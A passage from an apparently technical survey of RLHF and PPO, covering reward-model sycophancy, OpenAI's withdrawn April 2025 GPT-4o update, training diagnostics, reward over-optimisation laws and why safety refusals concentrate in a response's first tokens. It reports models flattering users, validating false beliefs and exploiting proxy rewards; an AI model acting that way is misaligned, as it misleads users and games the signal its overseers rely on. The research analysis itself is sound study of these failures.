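They also trace the condition to the labels. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the labelers correctly, agreement has a higher average reward than correction exactly when the average log-odds of choosing it over a correction are positive. Agreement can win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the rest beat it 1% of the time. Labelers then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so correction has the higher average reward.

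Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models meet the condition. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers applied best-of-n to an SFT model, sycophancy rose with n on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

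Their evidence on PPO is weaker. A public model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from, but the main comparison uses a single rate over all prompts, which doesn't show whether the increase came from the prompts where agreement scored higher. The scoring experiment is also limited because it used different instructions to generate the agreeing and correcting responses. The responses may therefore also differ in warmth or length, and the reward models may have responded to those differences.

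The theory also suggests a fix: subtract a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from increasing is β log(m_agree/m_correct), or zero if that is negative. In case A this is always 1 point. In case B it is 0.85 at a β of 1 and 2.4 at a β of 0.25, so a penalty chosen for one β may be too small for another. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this correction. The correction would need a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

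### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, and had to withdraw it days later because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

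OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of the update, which combined several changes, including an extra reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in Willison's *30th April 2025* (2025), had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

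A weighted sum of rewards can switch from favouring one behaviour to favouring another when a weight changes, even if every signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores corrections one point above agreement, and user feedback scores agreement two points above corrections. If feedback has a weight of 0.3, correction is ahead by 0.4 points. With a weight of 0.6, agreement is ahead by 0.2, so optimisation starts to favour it. OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

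User feedback may also be especially prone to this bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, since someone with a mistaken belief will tend to favor an answer that shares it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up data comes from people judging responses to their own prompts. The conjecture is untested, and too much changed at once in the GPT-4o update for it to serve as a test. OpenAI says that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, and Fortune (2025) reported a hacker's claim that changes to the system prompt may have contributed. OpenAI also doesn't say which reinforcement learning algorithm it used, so the update is evidence about optimising a reward, not about PPO in particular.

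The update's offline evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI judged those trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had added to the reward for this update.

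## What do reward and KL curves reveal during a PPO run?

Researchers plot measurements from a PPO run to decide whether to continue, change a setting or stop. PPO trains the policy to increase the reward, so the reward curve usually rises whether or not the responses get better. When Zheng and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Chinese model with a plain version of PPO, the reward went up and the training loss converged smoothly, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the higher-scoring policy to be better.

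They compared good and bad runs and found that KL divergence from the reference model, response length, and perplexity were more informative. Perplexity measures how uncertain the policy is about each next token. A perplexity of 4 means the policy is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity on the policy's own responses estimates its entropy per token, which many training logs report.

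### Six curves

The table describes typical patterns. Zheng and colleagues' experiments support the rows on reward, KL, length and entropy, while the clip fraction row follows from how PPO works.

| Curve | Healthy run | Failing run |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Rises, then levels off | Jumps or keeps rising while the responses get worse |
| KL from the reference model | Grows slowly, then levels off | Spikes or keeps climbing |
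| Response length | Shifts early, then settles | Keeps growing |
| Entropy (or perplexity) | Declines gently | Drops as responses converge on one pattern |
| Value loss | Falls early and stays low | Stays high or jumps |
| Clip fraction | Zero at the first step on each batch, small afterwards | Above zero at the first step, or large and growing |

The distribution of rewards can show a problem that the average hides. In Zheng and colleagues' failing runs, the rewards drifted from their original distribution and developed a long tail as the policy found patterns that scored abnormally high. The collapsed policy wrote longer responses and had lower perplexity on them. But length also rose and perplexity fell early in all their runs, including the stable ones, so an early shift alone is not a reason to stop a run.

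The value loss is the average squared gap between the value function's predictions and the rewards that followed. Zheng and colleagues made the start of training steadier by training the value function alone until this loss was near zero before updating the policy. Later in the run, a low value loss is weaker evidence that training is going well, because rewards are also easy to predict when the policy writes the same kind of response every time.

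The clip fraction is the share of tokens whose probability ratio lies outside PPO's clipping band. At the first update on a batch, the policy is still the one that generated the responses, so every ratio should be exactly 1. Huang and colleagues turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, because it gives the same token a slightly different probability on each pass. This moves the initial ratios away from 1 and makes the KL estimates unreliable. A clip fraction that starts at zero but becomes large within the batch suggests that the learning rate is too high or that PPO is reusing the batch too many times.

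When Zheng and colleagues normalised the rewards and capped them at 0.3 in either direction, they only delayed the failure. Training looked stable for a while, but KL and the other measurements kept rising slowly. Of the constraints they tried, only a penalty on KL or a bonus for entropy kept training stable for long, and the entropy bonus was very sensitive to its settings. Their final recipe, PPO-max, combined a KL penalty with reward normalisation and several smaller changes, and kept training stable for 10,000 steps. For the English model, human judges preferred the result to the SFT model by 62% to 5% on prompts testing harmlessness and by 44% to 30% on those testing helpfulness. But the Chinese model's scores on a set of exam questions fell, a loss that none of the six curves measures.

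### Two seeds that went wrong

Huang and colleagues ran their whole summarisation pipeline with four random seeds at each of three model sizes. Two of the four one-billion-parameter runs drifted 50 and 85 nats from the SFT model. Their KL penalties were 2.5 and 4.25 points, but a researcher choosing a checkpoint by penalised reward would still have picked them. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, their summaries beat the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

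The failure was obvious in the summaries, one of which began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia" and continued without spaces. Weak reward models probably contributed. At this size, they agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of summary pairs on average, compared with 73% for the 2.8-billion-parameter reward models and 77% for the 6.9-billion-parameter ones on the same pairs. But the other two seeds of the same size did not drift as far, so chance must also have played a part.

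*Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) reports a more abrupt failure. In early PPO runs, KL and reward both rose sharply as the policy began to produce empty lines, random characters and unfinished word endings. Normalising the reward stabilised training but slowed learning, and the final model scored no better than before on overlap with reference summaries. Neither the early runs nor the stabilised one improved the model, so a smooth KL curve can also mean that the policy is learning little.

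### When length stops explaining the reward

Reward models often favor long answers, so it helps to plot length and reward together. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model with PPO and saw both rise at first. Later the reward kept growing because of other changes in the responses. The curves don't show what those changes were or whether they were improvements. In side-by-side comparisons, the final model was better than the SFT model on some types of task and worse on others.

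Kutalev and Markoff attribute the late-stage deterioration to advantage normalisation, which most PPO implementations use. Before each update, PPO normalises the advantages across the batch, as GRPO does with the scores in a group. Advantages of −0.02, 0 and 0.02 therefore come out the same size as advantages of −2, 0 and 2. In their runs, this kept the updates at a steady size and made training much more stable. But once the policy has little left to gain, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and normalisation enlarges them to full size. The updates then push the weights in random directions, and the model slowly deteriorates while the reward curve stays flat.

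Kutalev and Markoff therefore tested the model during training on public benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and stopped the run when any score began to fall. This catches damage to general abilities, but a policy could still exploit the reward model without changing those scores.

### A second reward model as the judge

Researchers need an independent measure of quality throughout a run to see when a rising proxy reward stops being useful, but collecting enough human judgments is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used another reward model in place of people. They took the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold standard and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million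 and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n, and scored the responses with the gold model.

The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. This second stage is over-optimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold reward:

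$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants a and b differ by method and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues set the initial policy's average gold reward to zero, so R is the improvement over that policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. They chose the formulas by trial and error, but they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or 5.9 nats, and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The RL formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

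To find where the gold reward peaks under RL, set the derivative to zero:

$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd} = a - b\ln d - b = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

For a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = e, or about 2.7, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 nats.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
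| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 10 | −1.51 |

The gold reward curve is flat near its peak. Stopping at 4 nats loses 4% of the best possible gain and stopping at 16 loses 10%, so a researcher does not need to find the peak exactly. But the gold reward falls back to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is e times the distance of the peak. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to training time. By this formula, training for about 2.7 times as long as it takes to reach the peak removes the whole improvement.

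The peak is also sensitive to b. Lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the best gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models had smaller b under RL, while a stayed about the same. So a better reward model improves the result mainly because the policy can move further before gold reward starts to fall.

### Why the gold reward falls

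Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score favors both higher quality and positive noise. With equal variances, gold reward rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy reward, so the noise shrinks the gain but never reverses it.

Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the policy moves away from the responses on which the proxy was accurate. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may score an absurdly long answer even higher, although no comparison included one. They attribute b mostly to this kind of failure and a to random error. Their experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the model that labeled its data. The gold model can be wrong about what people want, and people can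 be wrong about which answer is correct, so actual quality may start to fall before the gold reward does.

Surprisingly, when Gao and colleagues varied the coefficient of the KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. A stronger penalty did allow a higher proxy reward at a given KL, but without a measurable gain in gold reward. They warn that the result could be sensitive to the other training settings. Zheng and colleagues found the penalty essential for stability. The two findings may be compatible, because a penalty that halts the policy's drift also keeps a long run from reaching the region where it collapses. Huang and colleagues' two failed runs also had a penalty, but it was too weak to keep them out of that region.

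KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy reward, though PPO's gold reward peaked higher. A policy with six billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

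The same kind of curve appears without PPO or a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold standard. The formula used for RL fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting the objective for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. PPO's noisy updates and value function therefore can't be the only causes of the decline.

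### The number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data too, but found no clean rule for how a and b depend on it. Below about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models hardly improved on guessing, whatever their size. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a law that includes the number of comparisons, M, alongside the KL budget, K. Apart from constants, the achievable improvement grows as

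$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The idea behind it is a simple selection problem. Imagine many possible responses whose true rewards come independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such responses is on average about σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. Picking the best of m moves the policy by at most ln m nats, so a budget of K nats allows a choice among about eᴷ responses and a gain of about σ√(2K). This is the square root of KL again. The data impose a separate limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and say nothing about the rest. If only a fraction p of those responses are relevant to a given prompt, the upper bound on the gain is

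$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\big(K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\big)}$$

Aouad and colleagues prove this bound for error-free and noisy labels, and construct cases that come within a constant factor of it. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase. With p = 1, increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the data limit on the gain by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

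They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, log M explained 99.0%, the square root of M 80% and M itself 57%. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than the square root of log M did. The difference between these two fits is clear only for the larger proxies with error-free labels.

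The experiment used 300 comparisons per prompt, so larger datasets also had more prompts, from 2 in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts and not from the number of labels.

This law adds a limit from the data to the earlier one, but it describes only the height of the peak, not the decline after it. It also can't yet be used to decide when to stop a PPO run. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the optimal policy, and they leave trained policies and human labels to future work. PPO reaches a higher KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so the KL budget may not apply to PPO. The bound also depends on p, which nobody knows for real prompts. For 90,000 comparisons, the data term is 12.1 nats if p is 1 and 5.2 nats if p is 0.001.

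### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

Even if inaccurate reward models cause over-optimisation, improving their accuracy may not be enough to make PPO work well. One of Zheng and colleagues' reward models was as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, but starting PPO from the 200-step version gave unsatisfactory results. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of how equally accurate reward models can differ in usefulness. Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, while the speed of training also depends on how far apart the scores are.

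In the simplest case, the policy has a separate adjustable weight θ for each response, and a softmax turns the weights into probabilities. The gradient of the expected reward for response y is then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. Suppose the policy writes A, B and C equally often, and C is truly the best and A the worst. A reward model that scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02 ranks every pair correctly. Another scores them 1, 0 and 2 and gets A and B the wrong way round. The gradient for C is 0.0033 with the accurate model and 0.33 with the inaccurate one, so the inaccurate model initially pushes the policy towards C a hundred times as hard.

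How quickly a policy can improve depends on the variance of the reward over the responses it is likely to write to a prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold lower variance raises this minimum tenfold. Multiplying every score by a constant would change the variance, so they put the reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The same reward model can have low variance for one policy and high variance for another, because the two policies write different responses.

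The experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a strong public reward model as the ground truth. Five proxy reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other sources. A sixth reward model was the ground truth with the gaps between its scores compressed, which keeps every ranking correct.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
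|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% |
| Trained half on the policy's responses | 0.56 | 64% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.31 | 59% |
| Ground truth | 0.26 | 100% |
| Ground truth, compressed | 0.11 | 100% |

The compressed model raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy even worked better than training on the ground truth directly. Over a longer run, the gains from proxies levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. After one pass, the correlation with the gain in ground-truth reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 for an average of variance and overall accuracy. The negative correlation is partly due to the experiment's design, which includes an artificial model that is perfectly accurate but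 raises the ground-truth reward slowly. Razin and colleagues say that accuracy often does help.

These experiments used RLOO, and some used GRPO. RLOO has no value function and compares each response with the average of others to the same prompt. The theory is about the gradient of the RLHF objective, which PPO also approximately follows, so PPO is likely to behave similarly, but these experiments didn't test it. When rewards are close together, PPO's normalisation of advantages could restore the size of the updates, but it would also enlarge errors from the value function and might produce the chaotic updates that Kutalev and Markoff describe.

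When low reward variance slows learning, the reward curve looks much like that of a policy with nothing left to learn. Logging the spread of rewards among several responses to the same prompt helps distinguish the two cases. If the spread is tiny from the beginning, the reward model is probably giving the policy little signal to learn from.

### Seventeen reward models, one policy

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Accuracy tests should therefore predict the results of best-of-n better than those of PPO. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern. The benchmark tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four, in areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, and includes a further test on questions with several correct answers. Across 113 reward models,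 the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results on standard language model tests.

They then ran PPO with 17 of the reward models, starting each run from the same eight-billion-parameter SFT model, Tulu 3. The SFT model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with very low benchmark scores tended to produce poor PPO results. But among reward models that suited the policy, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced results close to the DPO model's average, and the best run exceeded it.

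The exceptions were reward models that did not match the policy. Some started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta made from the same pretrained model as Tulu 3 but with different later training. These included top scorers on the benchmark, yet they often failed to improve the policy at all. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those PPO used. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should use a good reward model's recipe to train their own, rather than download the highest scorer.

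Razin and colleagues' theory suggests that the mismatch could occur because a reward model from another lineage gives nearly equal scores to the responses this policy tends to write. The reward model may also be less accurate on those responses. Malik and colleagues' results can't separate these explanations. Their paper also reports the best intermediate checkpoint of each run, which is useful for judging how much a reward model can help but doesn't show how quickly each run declined afterwards.

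### Retraining on the policy's outputs

A reward model works best on responses like those in its training data, so developers often collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Kutalev and Markoff found that a reward model trained on other language models' responses agreed with people on only 56% of pairs from their own model.

Gao and colleagues' formula gives an estimate of the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and every new reward model has the same a and b, adding up the rounds gives

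$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,\big(a - b\ln d + b\ln k\big)$$

At the peak in the earlier example, splitting the distance into two rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.36 to 2.30. This assumes that distances add up across rounds and that each new reward model is as good as the last. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and they say it must fail when the rounds become short enough.

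The second assumption is fragile because the policy now affects its own future reward. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) addresses this feedback loop. The reward model overrates some feature, and the policy produces it more often. The next reward model then learns from comparisons of the changed policy's outputs.

An error can easily survive this loop, because a pair in which both responses share a flaw gives the Bradley-Terry loss no direct evidence about it. Suppose half of the policy's responses contain a false but confident claim. If responses are paired at random, 50% of pairs have the claim in exactly one response, and careful labelers can penalise it. If the share of responses with the claim rises to 98%, only 3.9% of pairs differ in this way, or about 39 in a thousand newly labeled pairs. If the claim persuades the people labeling those pairs,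 retraining strengthens the error.

The source of the labels matters even more when no person provides them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) retrains the reward model on samples from the policy without new human judgments, partly by simulating preferences among them. This keeps the reward model's training data close to the policy's current outputs, but simulated preferences add no new information about what people want. Keeping older comparisons in the training data, or pairing the policy's responses with ones from the SFT model, would preserve more of the contrasts that can expose an error.

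Reward curves are also harder to interpret when training is repeated with a new reward model each round. Each reward model has its own scale and arbitrary zero point, so a curve that rises in every round does not show that the third policy is better than the first. Comparing the policies requires using the same evaluator for every round, one that is not used in training.

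## At which points in a response does the policy change?

The KL divergence on a training curve is one number for the whole response, so it doesn't show whether the policy changed its opening words, its conclusion or every part slightly. Language models write one token at a time, so researchers can split the divergence by token position.

### KL at each position

At token t, the trained model and the earlier model read the same prompt and the same preceding tokens, and each gives a probability distribution over the next token. The KL divergence between the two distributions, averaged over responses, is the per-position KL:

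$$D_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

If the trained model wrote the preceding tokens, the values at all positions add up to the KL divergence of the whole response.

Suppose a user asks for something the model should refuse, and responses are only two tokens long. The earlier model opens with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40% of the time, while the trained model opens with "Sorry" 90% of the time. The KL at the first position is 0.9 log(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.6), or 0.55 nats. After "Sorry", the earlier model gives two continuations equal probability and the trained model gives one of them 80%, so the KL is 0.19 nats. After "Sure", the two models give the same probabilities, so the KL is zero. Since 90% of the trained model's responses begin with "Sorry", the average KL at the second position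 is 0.17 nats, and the total for the response is 0.72 nats.

A researcher who measured the second position only on responses beginning with "Sure" would get zero, so the result depends on where the text came from. A low value late in a response means that the earlier model would continue in much the same way if given the same beginning, but it might have written a different response on its own.

### The first few tokens

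*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared chat models with their pretrained base models on the chat models' responses. On 1,000 examples, 77.7% of the tokens Llama-2-7B-Chat chose were also the pretrained model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The KL divergence between the two models fell as the response went on. The tokens that the pretrained model ranked lower mostly related to style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". The proportions were similar for Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which were trained with SFT but not RLHF, so reinforcement learning is not necessary for this pattern.

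In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers from another model. They then measured the KL divergence between each aligned model and its base model at each token of those answers. For both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, the divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than in later ones.

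Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the finished Llama 2 and Gemma models with their pretrained versions, so their curves combine the effects of every training stage and do not isolate the effect of PPO. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta followed SFT with several rounds of rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the model on the best of several sampled responses, and added PPO only after the fourth version. *Gemma* (2024) describes SFT followed by RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model and a "novel" reinforcement learning algorithm that it does not name.

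A separate group, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), isolated the effect of preference training in *Shallow Preference Signals*. They compared a Llama 3 model trained with several rounds of DPO against its own SFT checkpoint on 1,000 ordinary instructions. The KL divergence between the two was again high at the start of the response and then fell sharply. SFT therefore can't account for the whole pattern, at least when DPO follows it. None of these comparisons covers a model immediately before and after PPO.

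A small change at the start of a response may be enough to produce a refusal, because pretrained models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that pretrained Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test instructions. When they began its response with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. If training mainly changes the opening tokens, refusals depend on a small part of the response and may be less robust than ordinary tests suggest.

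The KL per token can be highest at the start of a response even when most of the total change comes later. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured a KL for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model of about 1.8 nats per token at the start of responses and about 0.5 later. At those rates, the first five tokens would add up to 9 nats and the next hundred to 50. Qi, Panda and colleagues' statement that most of the KL "budget" goes on the first few tokens would hold only if the later KL were much closer to zero.

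The effect of position may also partly reflect the pretrained model's uncertainty about the next token. *Nudging* (2024) reports that pretrained models disagree more often with their aligned versions where the pretrained model is less certain. The opening is one such place, since a response can begin in many reasonable ways.

### Young's proof

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that the concentration follows from the training objective. The proof assumes a function that gives each complete response a harm score between 0 and 1. Training minimises the sum of the expected harm, weighted by λ, and the KL divergence from the pretrained model. This is equivalent to the usual KL-penalised objective, with negative harm as the reward and a KL coefficient β of 1/λ.

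Let h_t be the expected harm once the first t tokens are fixed and the policy writes the rest. Each new token changes this expectation by an increment, Δ_t = h_t − h_{t−1}, and the increments add up to the final harm:

$$\text{Harm}(y) = h_0 + \sum_t \Delta_t$$

Before the policy chooses token t, the expected increment is zero, because h_{t−1} is already an average over the possible choices.

The other quantity is the score function, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's weights. It gives the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. Its average over tokens sampled from the policy is also zero, because the token probabilities always sum to one.

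The gradient of expected harm is the average of harm times the sum of the scores at all positions. Substituting the increments for harm produces a product for every pair of positions, and most of these products average to zero. An increment from an earlier token is already fixed when the policy chooses token t, so it only multiplies a score whose average is zero. An increment from a later token averages to zero whatever token t was. Only products from the same position remain:

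$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

A position therefore contributes to the expected gradient only if the tokens the policy might choose there lead to different expected harm. If the first k tokens determine the harm, h_t is the same for every choice after that point, so the covariance and the expected gradient are both zero there. Young calls k the harm horizon.

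In the two-token example, suppose "Sure" always leads to a harm of 1 and "Sorry" to a harm of 0. The policy starts with the earlier model's probabilities, and one weight sets the log-odds of "Sure".

| First token | Probability | Expected harm h₁ | Increment | Score | h₁ × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.6 | 1 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Sorry | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so raising the weight would increase harm, and training lowers the weight. For the second position, suppose the policy follows "Sure" with "here" 90% of the time and "but" 10% of the time. The scores for the log-odds of "here" are +0.1 and −0.9, and the harm is 1 either way. The average is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so this position contributes nothing.

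The formula for the optimal policy gives the same result. If all responses beginning with "Sure" have the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, exp(r/β), which cancels when we compute the probabilities of what follows "Sure". The second token therefore keeps its reference distribution after "Sure", however small β is.

### Does the opening settle the harm?

The proof assumes that the harm is already settled, but a real response can start with "Sure" and then decline. Suppose "Sure, here" has a harm of 1 and "Sure, but" a harm of 0. The gradient is then 0.216 at the first position and 0.054 at the second. Once training has reduced "Sure" to 1% of responses, the gradients are 0.0089 and 0.0009. Out of a thousand sampled responses, about ten begin with "Sure" and one of those declines, so the policy has very little to learn from.

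By contrast, the optimal policy at a β of 0.25 would follow "Sure" with "but" 86% of the time, compared with 10% for the reference model. In this version the objective favors a change at the second token, but the policy learns it slowly because it rarely starts with "Sure". Qi, Panda and colleagues similarly argue that in RLHF, a policy that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalized for what it would have written after a different opening.

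Young concludes that under the standard objective, better optimisation or more data can't produce changes deeper in the response. That holds if the opening completely determines whether the response is harmful. If it only usually does, training on a wider range of openings could change later tokens without a new objective.

For the intermediate case, Young uses the harm information at a position, which is the average squared increment and measures how much of the variance in harm that token resolves. In the second version of the example, the first token resolves 0.194 of the total variance of 0.248, and the second resolves the remaining 0.054. The gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of the harm information, so it fades gradually as less remains undecided. Young also argues that the per-position KL after training tracks harm information. However, the proof gives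 only an upper bound and only for small λ, whereas the β of 0.05 in Huang and colleagues' summarisation runs corresponds to a λ of 20.

That part of the argument also gives each position its own parameters, but a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so an update aimed at the first token can also change the distributions over later ones. Young's appendix accounts for this, showing that such changes are uncorrelated with harm beyond the horizon. Some KL divergence at late positions is therefore compatible with the theory and doesn't show that the model has learned to avoid harm there.

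The algebra works for any score on a complete response, including an ordinary reward. If the reward is for length, as in some of Singhal and colleagues' runs, the choice to stop or keep writing affects the reward until the end of the response, so the gradient reaches late positions.

It is less clear how early in a response ordinary preferences are settled. Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained reward models on only the beginnings of responses. One reward model trained on the first 40% of each response scored 76.4% on a benchmark, compared with 75.9% when trained on complete responses. On another dataset, average accuracy across four criteria was 88% with full responses, 87% with the first 40% and 70.5% with the first tenth. So much of the information is in the first half, but a good deal of it comes after the first few tokens. The beginning can also predict the preference without settling it, because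 a response that starts well usually continues well but can still be spoiled by a mistake near the end.

### The same push on every token

In practice, PPO estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples and relies on the value function to assign credit to each token. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *S2T-RLHF* that the value function does this badly when its predictions are small compared with the reward. The advantage of every token is then close to the reward of the whole response, and most tokens get an advantage of the same sign.

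This is consistent with Young's result, because tokens written after the harm is settled can get a strong push on a single sample even when the average push is zero. In the earlier case, "Sure" settles whether the response is harmful, the reward for harm is −1, and the value function always predicts 0. The second token then has an advantage of −1 whatever it is. If the policy wrote "here", the update lowers the log-odds of "here" by 0.1 units. If it wrote "but", the update raises the log-odds of "here" by 0.9 units. The policy writes "here" nine times as often as "but", so the two changes cancel on average.

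A single sample still moves the weights, by an amount whose standard deviation is 0.3. Averaging over a hundred such responses reduces this to 0.03. A value function that correctly predicted −1 after "Sure" would make the advantage zero and remove the noise. Better credit assignment would therefore make training steadier at late positions without creating a reason for the policy to change there.

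The cancellation is exact only if the value function's errors don't depend on the token being credited. Generalised advantage estimation with λ below 1 also uses predictions made after that token. In a longer response, a value function that wrongly predicted a better outcome after "but" than after "here" would consistently push the policy towards "but", even if the harm was already determined.

Chen and colleagues try to reduce the noise by dividing the reward first among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. In the first 1,000 steps, the average step-to-step change in the PPO objective fell from 0.011 to 0.001. But the reported deviations over three seeds, 0.034 and 0.013, are larger than that difference, so the evidence for steadier training is weak.

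### Two rival explanations

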